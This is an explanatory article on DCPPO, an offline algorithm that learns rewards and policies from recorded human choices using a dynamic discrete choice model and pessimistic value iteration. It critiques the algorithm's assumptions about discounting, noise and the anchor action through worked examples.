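# DCPPO: Learning Rewards and Policies from Human Choices with a Dynamic Discrete Choice Model and Pessimism

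## The problem: learning a good policy from recorded human choices

Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization (DCPPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed it to find a near-optimal way of acting when the rewards are not given and the only data is a fixed record of one person's choices. DCPPO estimates from the record how much the person values each option, infers the reward that would explain those values, and then plans for that reward, penalizing options for which the record has little evidence. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting plan falls short of the best possible one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. The proof assumes that the person chooses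 in the way a particular econometric model describes and that the record covers what the best plan would do. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

### Decisions in steps

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At step h the decision-maker is in a state s, takes an action a from a finite list, collects a reward r_h(s,a) and moves to a random next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. Li and colleagues scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H, and they start every episode in the same state.

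A simple example with H = 2 is dinner on a Sunday and the Monday after it. The fridge is empty on Sunday. Each evening a person chooses between eating in and ordering a takeaway, and the rewards (invented here) represent how much the person enjoys the evening.

| State | Eat in | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fridge | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Leftovers in the fridge | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Cooking from an empty fridge is a chore on the night, but with probability 0.8 it leaves leftovers for Monday. Ordering leaves none.

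A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its state value V is the expected total reward from a state onwards, and its action value Q is the expected total from taking a particular action first and following π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + the expected value of V_{h+1} at the next state

V_h(s) = the average of Q_h(s,a) over actions, weighted by π_h(a|s)

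There is nothing left to earn after the final step, so we can calculate values backwards from there. Suppose someone tosses a coin at every dinner to choose between eating in and ordering. On Monday, leftovers are worth (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and an empty fridge is worth 0.5. Eating in on Sunday is then worth 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.14 and ordering is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10, so the expected total over the two days is their average, 1.12. Under the optimal policy π⋆, the person reheats leftovers on Monday if there are any and orders otherwise, which raises the Monday values to 1.0 and 0.6. Eating in on Sunday is then worth 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.32 and ordering is worth 1.20, so the optimal choice on Sunday is to cook.

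Li and colleagues score a policy by its suboptimality, the expected total reward of the optimal policy minus that of the policy in question:

SubOpt(π) = V_1 under π⋆ − V_1 under π

For the coin-tosser, the suboptimality is 1.32 − 1.12 = 0.20. Suboptimality never exceeds H, so an upper bound greater than H is uninformative.

The score counts every step in full, but the person who produced the record may give later steps less weight. Li and colleagues represent this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the future weighs in the person's choices. Someone with γ = 0 considers only tonight. On Sunday, such a person compares 0.4 for cooking with 0.6 for the takeaway and leans towards the takeaway, although cooking is better by 0.12 over the two days. A program that imitated them accurately would repeat the mistake, so DCPPO has to learn what the person enjoys and then plan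 better than they do. This scoring treats impatience as an error to correct, although it could also be seen as part of what the person wants.

### What counts as human feedback

The data consist of n episodes from a single person and record only the person's state and action at each step. In the example, this would be a diary of 100 weekends that records what was in the fridge and whether the person ate in, but not how much they enjoyed it. The learner also does not know the behaviour policy π_b, which gives the person's probability of taking each action in each state.

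Most readers will know reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from language models, where the feedback is of a different kind and people typically compare two outputs and pick the better one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF, including its use for ChatGPT, as learning a reward from preferences between two trajectory segments, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Most RLHF theory also studies comparisons. For example, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses judgements between two or more options. Work on learning from a fixed dataset uses the same kind of feedback. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov) studies language-model methods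 that use a fixed set of responses and preferences among them, and *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes preferences between two whole trajectories.

In the setting of Li and colleagues, the learner works from a record of a person's choices, and nobody is asked to judge them. The task is therefore close to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and "human feedback" in the paper's title should be read in that broad sense. One can also treat a recorded choice as a comparison in which the person preferred the chosen action to every other available action, and Zhu and colleagues bring RLHF and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning into a single framework.

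Still, comparisons and choices carry different information. If someone compares two finished weekends and prefers the first, the usual assumption is that the first contained more reward, though Knox and colleagues question this. Ordering a takeaway on Sunday tells us less about Sunday's reward, because the choice also depends on what the person expects of Monday, given how they will act later and how much they value the future. To recover the reward, the learner has to remove the effect of the expected future, which DCPPO does in a separate stage. One-step problems, called bandits, have no future rewards to account for. According to Li and colleagues, most earlier RLHF research considered only bandits.

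### Why a fixed record can mislead

The record is offline data, meaning the learner cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the person for another weekend. The paper's closing section describes DCPPO as an "online" algorithm, but this is evidently a slip. With two states and two actions, 100 weekends would be plenty. Suppose instead that the person can cook any of forty dishes, and that a fish stew appears in the diary only twice. Its true value over the two days is 0.9, against 1.2 for a takeaway, but an estimate based on two appearances can be far off, and this one comes out at 1.4. A planner that picks the highest estimate will then choose fish stew every Sunday.

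Taking the maximum over forty noisy estimates favours those that are too high, and the errors are largest where the data are thinnest. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If a policy always chooses the stew, Mondays keep starting with a fridge full of leftover stew, a state the diary hardly contains, so the estimates for Monday are poor too. This mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy goes on to visit is called distribution shift. An online learner would cook the stew, observe a worse evening than predicted and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't make that correction, so DCPPO subtracts an allowance for error before it compares options.

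### Features, and what the linear MDP assumes

Forty dishes and a realistic variety of fridge contents make thousands of combinations of state and action, most of which no diary would ever contain. The learner therefore needs some way to carry evidence over from one combination to another. Li and colleagues give it a feature vector φ(s,a), a list of d numbers that describe a state and an action. For a dinner these might be the price, the cooking time and the number of portions. They assume that the reward is linear in the features,

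r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · w_h

where w_h is a list of d unknown weights. The learner then has d numbers to estimate at each step, however many states there are, and what it finds out about other dishes also bears on the stew. For the sake of the proofs, Li and colleagues limit the length of φ(s,a) to 1 and that of w_h to √d.

Planning needs more than a linear reward, because the learner must also predict what an action leads to. Here Li and colleagues borrow the linear MDP from earlier theory, a model in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. In their version, for every function V of the next state with values between 0 and H − h, there must be a vector u_h such that

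the expected value of V at the next state, given s and a, = φ(s,a) · u_h

The tabular case satisfies this most easily. There, φ has one entry for each combination of state and action, equal to 1 for the current combination and 0 for the rest. The two-state kitchen has four combinations, so d = 4. With the optimal Monday values of 1.0 and 0.6, the entry of u_1 for "empty fridge, eat in" is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The table is exact, but data on one combination doesn't help estimate the entries for others, and d grows with the number of combinations.

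The assumption is restrictive when the feature vector is short. Because it must hold for every V, two options with the same features must lead to every next state with the same probabilities. If φ listed only price and cooking time, a pot of soup for six and a risotto for one that matched on both would count as the same action, although only the soup leaves food for Monday. Whoever picks the features must include everything about an action that affects what comes next, without having seen the rewards. Li and colleagues also prove a version of their result for kernel methods, which allow infinitely many features, but the expected next value must still belong to the class of functions that the kernel defines.

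### From three difficulties to three stages

Li and colleagues name three difficulties, and DCPPO has a stage for each.

The behaviour policy is unknown, so DCPPO estimates it by maximum likelihood, finding the action values that make the recorded choices most probable. If the diary shows takeaways on 55 Sundays out of 100, then when the person chose, ordering must have been worth slightly more to them than not ordering.

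The learner doesn't see the reward either. DCPPO recovers it by rearranging the Bellman equation, so that the reward equals the action value minus γ times the value the person could expect from the next step. It then fits a reward to these differences by regression on the features. For a person with γ = 0, there is no future value to subtract, so the takeaway's slightly higher action value means only that the person enjoys Sunday slightly more with it.

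Li and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as poor data coverage combined with a large state space. Pessimistic value iteration addresses the poor coverage. It works backwards from the last step, as in the kitchen calculation, estimates from the record where each action leads, and subtracts a larger penalty where there is less data. The features address the large state space in all three stages. In the kitchen, the diary would show leftovers after about four home-cooked Sundays in five, and the person's choices on Mondays would show how much they like eating leftovers. If a convention fixes the zero point of the values and the penalties are small enough, the planner can combine this information and recommend cooking on Sunday, which the person did less than half the time.

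The stages run in sequence on the same n episodes, so an error in the estimated choice probabilities carries over into the action values, then the reward, and then the plan. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the data include the rewards, so the penalty only has to account for uncertainty about the consequences of actions. In DCPPO, the penalty also has to account for error in the estimated reward, which Li and colleagues identify as the reason it is harder to design.

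### Publication

Li and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 29 May 2023 and revised it on 31 May and 3 July. They presented a shorter version as a poster at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in the workshop "Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback". ICML lists *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* a second time with the preprint's longer abstract, probably for the workshop "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning". The paper appears to have had no later journal or conference version. Its arXiv record gives no journal reference, and Li's own publication list, whose newest entries are from NeurIPS 2024, still includes it under preprints.

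The workshop text of *Reinforcement learning with Human Feedback* states its main bound for the linear case without a factor for the number of actions, but the July version includes one. Neither version contains an experiment with real or simulated people, so the case for DCPPO depends on its proofs and on how well their assumptions fit the people whose choices it would learn from.

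## How the human is assumed to choose

### Rust's bus engines

To infer what a person enjoys from their choices, DCPPO needs a model of how enjoyment leads to choices. Li and colleagues use the dynamic discrete choice (DDC) model from econometrics. Its classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. A replacement was expensive, but an old engine cost more to maintain and was more likely to break down. Rust had ten years of mileage and replacement records for 104 buses, and he wanted to find the costs that would explain Zurcher's decisions.

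This is a Markov decision process in which the state is the mileage since the last replacement. Zurcher sometimes treated two buses with the same mileage differently. If he always picked the best action, no reward that depends on mileage alone could explain this, barring exact ties. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how DDC models explain such differences by adding something to the state that the person sees and the researcher does not. For example, Zurcher might have heard an engine knocking, or had a mechanic free that week. Each action is then worth Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for whatever the researcher can't see. Rust built on the economist Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices, which has the same hidden term but doesn't include the future effects of a choice.

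### How the noise produces the choice rule

At each step, the person sees a noise term ε(a) for every action and takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, where a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Kang (2026) derives the choice probabilities from these assumptions in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

Suppose the noise on action a is x. The person takes a if every other action a′ has noise below x + Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′). Because the draws are independent, the probability of this is a product with one factor for each other action:

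exp(−e^(−x) · e^(Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)))

We then multiply by the density of x, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), and integrate over all x. Writing S for the sum of e^(Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)) over all actions, a included, we get

∫ e^(−x) · exp(−S · e^(−x)) dx = 1/S

which is the same as

π_b(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′)

Economists call this rule the multinomial logit and computer scientists call it softmax. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces it to three independent origins: Luce's 1959 choice axiom, McFadden's hidden-term model, and the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The literature on inverse reinforcement learning calls people who follow the rule "Boltzmann-rational" after the Boltzmann distribution.

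With two actions, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the better action's Q minus the other's. For the short-sighted cook from the kitchen example, the gap on Sunday is 0.2, so the cook gets a takeaway on 55% of Sundays. Only differences in Q affect the choice, so Li and colleagues need an anchor action to set the zero point.

### What tomorrow is worth

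The Q in the choice rule includes the future, discounted by the person's own γ. Li and colleagues define it by

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + γ × the expected value of V_{h+1} at the next state

V_h(s) = Σ_a π_b(a|s) Q_h(s,a)

The first line is the standard one, but the second is not. In Rust's model, when the noise has mean zero,

V_h(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_h(s,a)

To compare the two, take logarithms of the choice rule, which gives log π_b(a|s) = Q(s,a) − log Σ exp Q, and average over the actions with weights π_b:

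log Σ exp Q = Σ π_b Q − Σ π_b log π_b

The last term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice. It is zero when the person is certain to take one action and log k when they are equally likely to take each of k actions.

The entropy term appears because, in Rust's model, the noise ε is part of what the person enjoys. Someone in the mood for noodles, for example, gets extra enjoyment from ordering them. People tend to choose an action when its noise is high, and Kang shows that the noise on the chosen action averages −log π_b(a|s). The person always takes the best action given what they know, and their behaviour looks random only to someone who can't see ε.

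In the recursion of Li and colleagues, the noise affects the choice but adds nothing to V, so it acts as error. The person orders the takeaway because it seems better than it is, and they get only its Q. They also anticipate such errors, because V averages over what they will actually do on Monday. The usual model in inverse reinforcement learning, as Skalse and Abate (2022) define it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses the optimal Q in the choice rule, so the person makes errors now but plans as if they will make none later.

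For Monday in the kitchen, the three models give these values:

| Model | V | Leftovers | Empty fridge | The noise is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's DDC model | log Σ exp Q | 1.51 | 1.20 | enjoyment |
| DCPPO | Σ π_b Q | 0.84 | 0.51 | error that the person foresees |
| Usual Boltzmann-rational model | max Q | 1.00 | 0.60 | error that the person does not foresee |

Sunday's choice depends on how much better leftovers are than an empty fridge. The models roughly agree here because both fridges offer two options of similar value. With γ = 1, the person cooks on 51%, 52% and 53% of Sundays respectively. DCPPO's and Rust's models would differ more if one fridge held forty equally good dishes and the other held just one of them. In DCPPO's model, the two fridges would be worth the same, so the person would have no reason to go shopping for more options. In Rust's model, the full fridge would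 be worth log 40 ≈ 3.7 more, over three times the largest possible reward for an evening, because one of forty dishes is likely to suit the person's mood. The person would therefore go shopping to keep their options open.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that V changes if the noise counts as reward, but say that "such a difference does not add complexity to our analysis". This seems right for the proofs. Kang shows that the log-sum formula never changes by more than the largest change in Q, so errors in the estimated Q would not grow when passed through it. But the two definitions lead to different rewards from the same choices, and we can't tell from the choices alone which is correct. If the only restriction on the reward is the zero point set by the anchor action, either definition can fit any set of choice probabilities perfectly. Li and colleagues also equate their V with the "ex-ante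 value function" of econometrics, but econometricians normally use that term for the version that includes the noise.

### What else the model takes for granted

Li and colleagues call the person "bounded-rational", but the person's only limits are noise and short-sightedness. The person knows the exact value of all forty dishes and then chooses among them unreliably. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this objection to Boltzmann models in general, since someone would have to estimate the action values perfectly to follow the rule perfectly.

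To know the exact value of each action, people need correct beliefs about what it leads to, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose someone thinks that cooking leaves leftovers half the time, when it actually does so 80% of the time. They will cook less often than they would if they knew this, and DCPPO will underestimate how much they enjoy cooking. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and cite a study that attributes professional tennis players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. Forgetting can cause similar errors in DCPPO's estimates. If someone forgets the leftovers at the back of the fridge and orders in, DCPPO will underestimate how much they like leftovers.

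DCPPO also takes the discount factor γ as an input, so somebody has to know it in advance, and it assumes that the person discounts exponentially, giving weight γ^t to a reward t steps away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later is 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. An exponential discounter without noise would never buy a membership in order to exercise and then change their mind. A learner who assumed a constant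 γ would have to attribute the purchase to noise or to a taste for buying memberships. The two-day kitchen example can't reveal this problem because it has only one delay, which a single number can describe.

All the episodes must come from one person whose tastes stay the same. The reward can differ between Sunday and Monday, but not between January and June. Suppose a couple share a diary and take turns to decide, and one cooks on 90% of their turns and the other on 10%. The diary will contain equal amounts of cooking and ordering, so DCPPO will treat the two as equally good, which is true for neither person. A single person's diary avoids this problem, but one long enough to be useful may well cover years in which their tastes change.

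DCPPO requires the noise to be independent across actions, so it treats a duplicate option as a new one. Suppose someone likes cooking and noodles equally and chooses each half the time, and then the noodle bar appears on a second delivery app. The model gives the new listing its own noise and predicts that the person will choose cooking and each listing one third of the time. A real person would presumably keep cooking half the time and split their noodle orders between the apps. From those shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, DCPPO would infer that cooking is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than noodles, on a scale where an evening's reward can't exceed 1. The noise must also be independent across steps, which excludes lasting moods and circumstances, such as a cold that stops someone from cooking on both Sunday and Monday. Rawat and Rust say that economists accept restrictions like these largely for computational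 reasons.

Li and colleagues fix the scale of the noise at 1, which makes its standard deviation about 1.28, more than the range of a one-step reward. At the last step, a person choosing between the best possible reward and the worst picks the best e/(1 + e) = 73% of the time. If they choose among forty dishes, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, they pick the good one 6.5% of the time.

Fixing the scale is harmless by itself, because someone with a third of the noise makes the same choices as someone with standard noise and rewards three times as large, and tripling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. However, Li and colleagues also cap rewards at 1. Together, the cap and the fixed scale exclude anyone who would choose the better action more than 73% of the time in that last-step choice. A higher cap would include such people but would also increase the exponential factor in the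 bound.

Noise is more of a problem if its amount varies, for example because someone chooses carelessly when tired. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* cites Wilcox's argument that noise levels are not comparable across contexts unless one rescales utility in each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting the noise parameter to give less weight to judgements that are probably biased.

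### Impatience and noise as mistakes

Using the undiscounted score means treating impatience as a mistake, and this changes the recommendation for Sunday if the person is impatient enough. With the person's own γ, cooking would score 0.4 + 0.92γ and ordering takeaway 0.6 + 0.6γ, so a planner would recommend ordering whenever γ is below 0.625. Under the undiscounted score, cooking is best whatever γ is.

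The score also leaves out the noise, which can matter more. If the noise is real enjoyment, someone who finds leftovers on Monday gets 1.51 on average by choosing for themselves, because they can follow their mood, but only 1.00 by following the "optimal" rule of always reheating. The policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the person's own choices only if the noise is error.

The right reading probably depends on the task. Rawat and Rust observe that people can't be perfect optimizers if a program like AlphaZero beats all of them at chess. A chess blunder presumably brings the player no private pleasure, whereas a change of mind about dinner more likely reflects what the person wants that evening.

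### Evidence on the choice rule

The softmax rule fits simple decisions fairly well. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses laboratory experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample of balls came from. A logit model scored 3,554 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and a rule with sharp cut-offs and the same number of parameters scored 3,912. A small neural network made nearly the same predictions as the logit, so the logit seems to capture most of the predictable pattern in people's choices. But these were one-off judgements that required no planning.

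In longer tasks, people's errors look less like independent noise, because people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models this by assuming that a person draws a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it. This model predicted human behaviour better than Boltzmann rationality in the paper's experiments. The paper also concludes that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when researchers already know the reward, they can't use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour. For example, if someone misses the leftovers every week because they never look at the back of the fridge, observing them for more weeks won't correct the estimate of how much they value leftovers.

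Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue more broadly that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. Their position paper has no experiments and mostly concerns people who instruct or evaluate a system. It gives reason to doubt that one fixed reward and one noise level are enough, but it doesn't measure the resulting errors.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper is more precise about how a wrong model affects the inferred reward when data are unlimited. The shape of the noise matters little, because someone who wrongly assumes the usual Boltzmann-rational model will still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. An error in the discount factor is more serious. If nothing restricts the reward, choices made under one discount factor can't guarantee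 the right optimal policy under another, even when the model of the person is correct. DCPPO switches discount factors in this way, inferring the reward with the person's γ and then planning without discounting, so its guarantee relies on the anchor action to restrict the reward.

A wrong γ is worse still. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in γ, or in the transition probabilities, can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. They also note that published estimates of human discounting cover a fairly large range, so we can't expect to know γ exactly. Their theorem covers the worst case over all possible rewards, and they suggest that restricting the rewards may reduce the problem. Li and colleagues restrict them through the features and the anchor action, so small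 errors in γ may do less damage to DCPPO than the theorem allows.

### Why use the model anyway

The best argument for the model is that it is tractable. Gumbel noise gives an exact formula for the choice probabilities, whereas normally distributed noise would require numerical approximation. When the values are linear in the features, the log-likelihood is also concave, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the model can also be justified by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is already known.

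The model also allows for short-sightedness, which would otherwise bias the estimated reward. If someone orders takeaways because they ignore the effect on Monday, a learner that assumed γ = 1 would overestimate how much they like takeaways compared with cooking.

Rawat and Rust also cite two studies in which researchers fitted a DDC model to a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group in a field experiment would behave. In the DDC tradition, though, the noise counts as part of what people want, so these results aren't direct evidence for the recursion that Li and colleagues use. At least one recent paper, *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), which studies how people choose airlines, values the future by the same softmax-weighted average as that recursion, but only as a robustness check.

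## Recovering the reward from the choices

DCPPO's first two stages make up a procedure that Li and colleagues call Algorithm 1. It starts at the last step, H, and works back to the first. At each step h it does the following:

1. Find the action values Q̂_h that make the recorded choices most probable. These maximize the average of Q(s,a) − log Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′) over the n episodes, which is the average log-probability of the recorded choices.
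2. Turn the values into choice probabilities: π̂_h(a|s) = exp Q̂_h(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q̂_h(s,a′).
3. Average the values using those probabilities: V̂_h(s) = Σ_a π̂_h(a|s) Q̂_h(s,a).
4. Find the reward r̂_h that minimizes the sum over episodes of (r(s,a) + γ V̂_{h+1}(s′) − Q̂_h(s,a))², plus a penalty on complicated rewards. Here s′ is the recorded next state.

### From choices to action values

Rust's original method solved the decision-maker's whole planning problem again for every candidate reward, which becomes infeasible when there are many states. In 1993 the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way around this, which DCPPO borrows. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule for two actions and subtracting gives

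log π_b(a|s) − log π_b(a0|s) = Q_h(s,a) − Q_h(s,a0)

so the choice probabilities already determine the differences in value. If someone with an empty fridge orders noodles 60 times and cooks soup 20 times, noodles are worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 more to them than soup, including whatever each one leads to.

Counting like this only works if the same state comes up often. In the linear case, Li and colleagues assume that Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ_h. The fit then becomes a logistic regression with d unknown weights, so choices made in one state also inform the estimates for similar states.

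### From action values to rewards

With the action values estimated, DCPPO computes Q̂_h(s,a) − γ V̂_{h+1}(s′) for every episode and fits a linear function of the features to the results. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The solution has a closed form:

ŵ_h = (Λ_h + λI)^(−1) Σ_i φ(s_i,a_i) · (Q̂_h(s_i,a_i) − γ V̂_{h+1}(s_i′))

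Λ_h = Σ_i φ(s_i,a_i) φ(s_i,a_i)ᵀ

and r̂_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · ŵ_h. In the tabular case, this adds up the targets for each combination of state and action and divides by the number of appearances plus λ. With λ = 1, a fish stew that appears twice gets two thirds of its average target, and a takeaway that appears 55 times gets 55/56 of its average.

This stage doesn't need a transition model. The regression averages over the recorded next states, so the learner doesn't have to estimate the 0.8 probability that cooking leaves leftovers.

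Kang shows that when a learner fits Q by minimizing the squared Bellman error, using a single recorded next state in place of an average adds an extra term to the error, γ² times the variance of the next state's value. That term depends on Q, so it biases the estimate however much data there is. But DCPPO fixes Q̂ and V̂ before it fits the reward, so the extra term is the same for every candidate reward and does not affect the estimated reward.

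### A two-step example

Suppose that at step 1 a person can take A, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; take B, which gives 0.7 and leads to step 2; or stop, which gives 0 and ends the episode. At step 2 they can collect 0.9 or stop. The best plan is to take B and then collect, for a total reward of 1.6.

At step 2 the person collects with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711, so V = 0.711 × 0.9 = 0.640. If the person has γ = 1, B is worth 0.7 + 0.640 = 1.340 to them at step 1, and they choose B with probability 0.507, choose A with probability 0.361 and stop with probability 0.133. With unlimited data, DCPPO recovers B's value as log(0.507/0.133) = 1.340 and subtracts V, which gives the correct reward of 0.7.

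The table compares this with two people who don't fit the learner's assumptions. The first is myopic (γ = 0), but the learner assumes γ = 1. The second has γ = 1 and counts the noise as enjoyment, as in Rust's model, so step 2 is worth log(1 + e^0.9) = 1.241 to them. For the second person, B's immediate reward is 0 instead of 0.7.

| | γ = 1, as assumed | Myopic | Noise is enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
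| True reward of B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Value of B from the choices | 1.340 | 0.700 | 1.241 |
| Recovered reward of B | 0.700 | 0.060 | 0.601 |
| Planned total for B, then collect | 1.600 | 0.960 | 1.501 |
| True total for B, then collect | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| DCPPO's plan (A pays 1) | B | A | B |
| Best plan | B | B | A |

For the myopic person, DCPPO subtracts future value that they never considered. It therefore underestimates B's immediate reward and recommends A, which loses 0.6. For the person who enjoys following their mood at step 2, it subtracts too little and attributes the rest to B's immediate reward. More data would not correct either mistake, because the estimated choice probabilities are already exact.

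The learner can't tell from the choices that γ is wrong. A myopic person who gets 0.7 from B makes the same choices as a person with γ = 1 who gets 0.06 from it. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Rust with showing in 1994 that the discount factor is not identifiable without further restrictions. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) obtains such restrictions from knowledge about the rewards. For instance, if the learner knew that an option C gave the same reward as B but ended the episode, the logarithm of the ratio of B choices to C choices would equal 0.640γ.

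Without such knowledge, the learner can at least check how much the answer depends on γ. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) gives conditions under which the recovered utility only rises or only falls as the assumed discount factor increases. For the myopic person, B's recovered reward falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.06 as the assumed γ increases from 0 to 1, and the plan is wrong only if the assumed γ is above 0.94.

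### The anchor action

Because choices reveal only differences in value, Li and colleagues fix the zero point by assuming that an anchor action a0 has Q_h(s,a0) = 0 in every state. They remark that this "does not affect our further analysis". They don't work out what happens if the assumption is false, but we can deduce it from their equations.

The assumption is strong. Rewards can't be negative, and the person takes every action with some probability, so when γ > 0 an action has zero value only if it gives no reward and leads only to states where no action gives any. In effect, the anchor action must end the process, like "stop" in the example. The kitchen has no such action, since eating in and ordering both always give a positive reward.

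Suppose the learner uses an anchor whose true value is c_h(s) = Q_h(s,a0) instead of zero. The fit then returns Q_h(s,a) − c_h(s). The choice probabilities are still right, so V_h is also too low by c_h(s), and the recovered reward is

(Q_h − c_h) − γ P_h(V_{h+1} − c_{h+1}) = r_h − c_h + γ P_h c_{h+1}

where P_h denotes the expected value at the next state. If the planner adds up these rewards over an episode without discounting, most of the terms cancel, and on average it gets

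the true total − c_1(s_1) − (1 − γ) × (c_2(s_2) + … + c_H(s_H))

Every episode starts in the same state, so c_1(s_1) doesn't affect the comparison between plans. If γ = 1, the last term vanishes and the optimal policy is unchanged, which is consistent with the remark. If γ < 1, the planner is biased against states where the anchor is valuable, unless the anchor has the same value in every state.

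The short-sighted cook (γ = 0) shows that changing the anchor, which sets the zero point, can change the planner's recommendation even when the diary is the same. If the learner uses ordering as the anchor, its value on Monday is 0.6 with or without leftovers, and the planner correctly prefers cooking on Sunday by 0.12. If the learner uses eating in, the anchor is worth 1.0 with leftovers and 0.4 without. The planner then scores cooking at 0.04 and ordering at 0.40, so it recommends ordering.

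In the linear version, Li and colleagues also set φ(s,a0) = 0 to make Q_h(s,a0) zero, which is incompatible with the linear MDP assumption unless a0 ends the episode. In a linear MDP, the expected next value is always φ(s,a) · u_h, so it must be 0 after a0. But if a0 leads to another state and V equals 1 everywhere, the expected next value must be 1.

If the anchor action a0 doesn't end the episode, the plan can be wrong even with γ = 1, because a0's zero features force both its recovered reward and its expected next value to zero. For a cook with γ = 1 and "eat in" as the anchor, the planner scores cooking on Sunday at 0 and ordering a takeaway at 0.03, so it again picks the takeaway.

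Econometricians usually fix the anchor's reward instead of its value. Kang restates a 2002 theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, which shows that if r(s,a0) = 0 in every state, the choice probabilities, the transitions and γ together determine all the other rewards. In Rust's model, the anchor's row of the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = −log π_b(a0|s) + γ × the expected value of V at the next state after a0

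and the learner can solve this for V without knowing any other reward. An anchor of this kind can lead anywhere. Ordering would work in the kitchen, because a takeaway is equally enjoyable whatever is in the fridge. Setting its reward to 0 instead of 0.6 lowers the reward for every evening by 0.6 and doesn't change the plan. Somebody still has to know that the takeaway's reward is constant, though, since *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that data can't refute this kind of normalization without further restrictions.

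### How accurate the estimates are

Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 covers the estimated choice probabilities and action values. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

the average of ‖π̂_h − π_b,h‖₁² ≤ O(log(H·N/δ) / n)

the average of ‖Q̂_h − Q_h‖₁² ≤ O(H² e^(2H) |A|² log(H·N/δ) / n)

The averages are over the recorded states, ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute errors over actions, and |A| is the number of actions. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the model class to within 1/n, which measures the size of the class. In the linear case, log N is at most proportional to d log n. Both bounds on the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound for the action values is larger by a factor of H² e^(2H) |A|².

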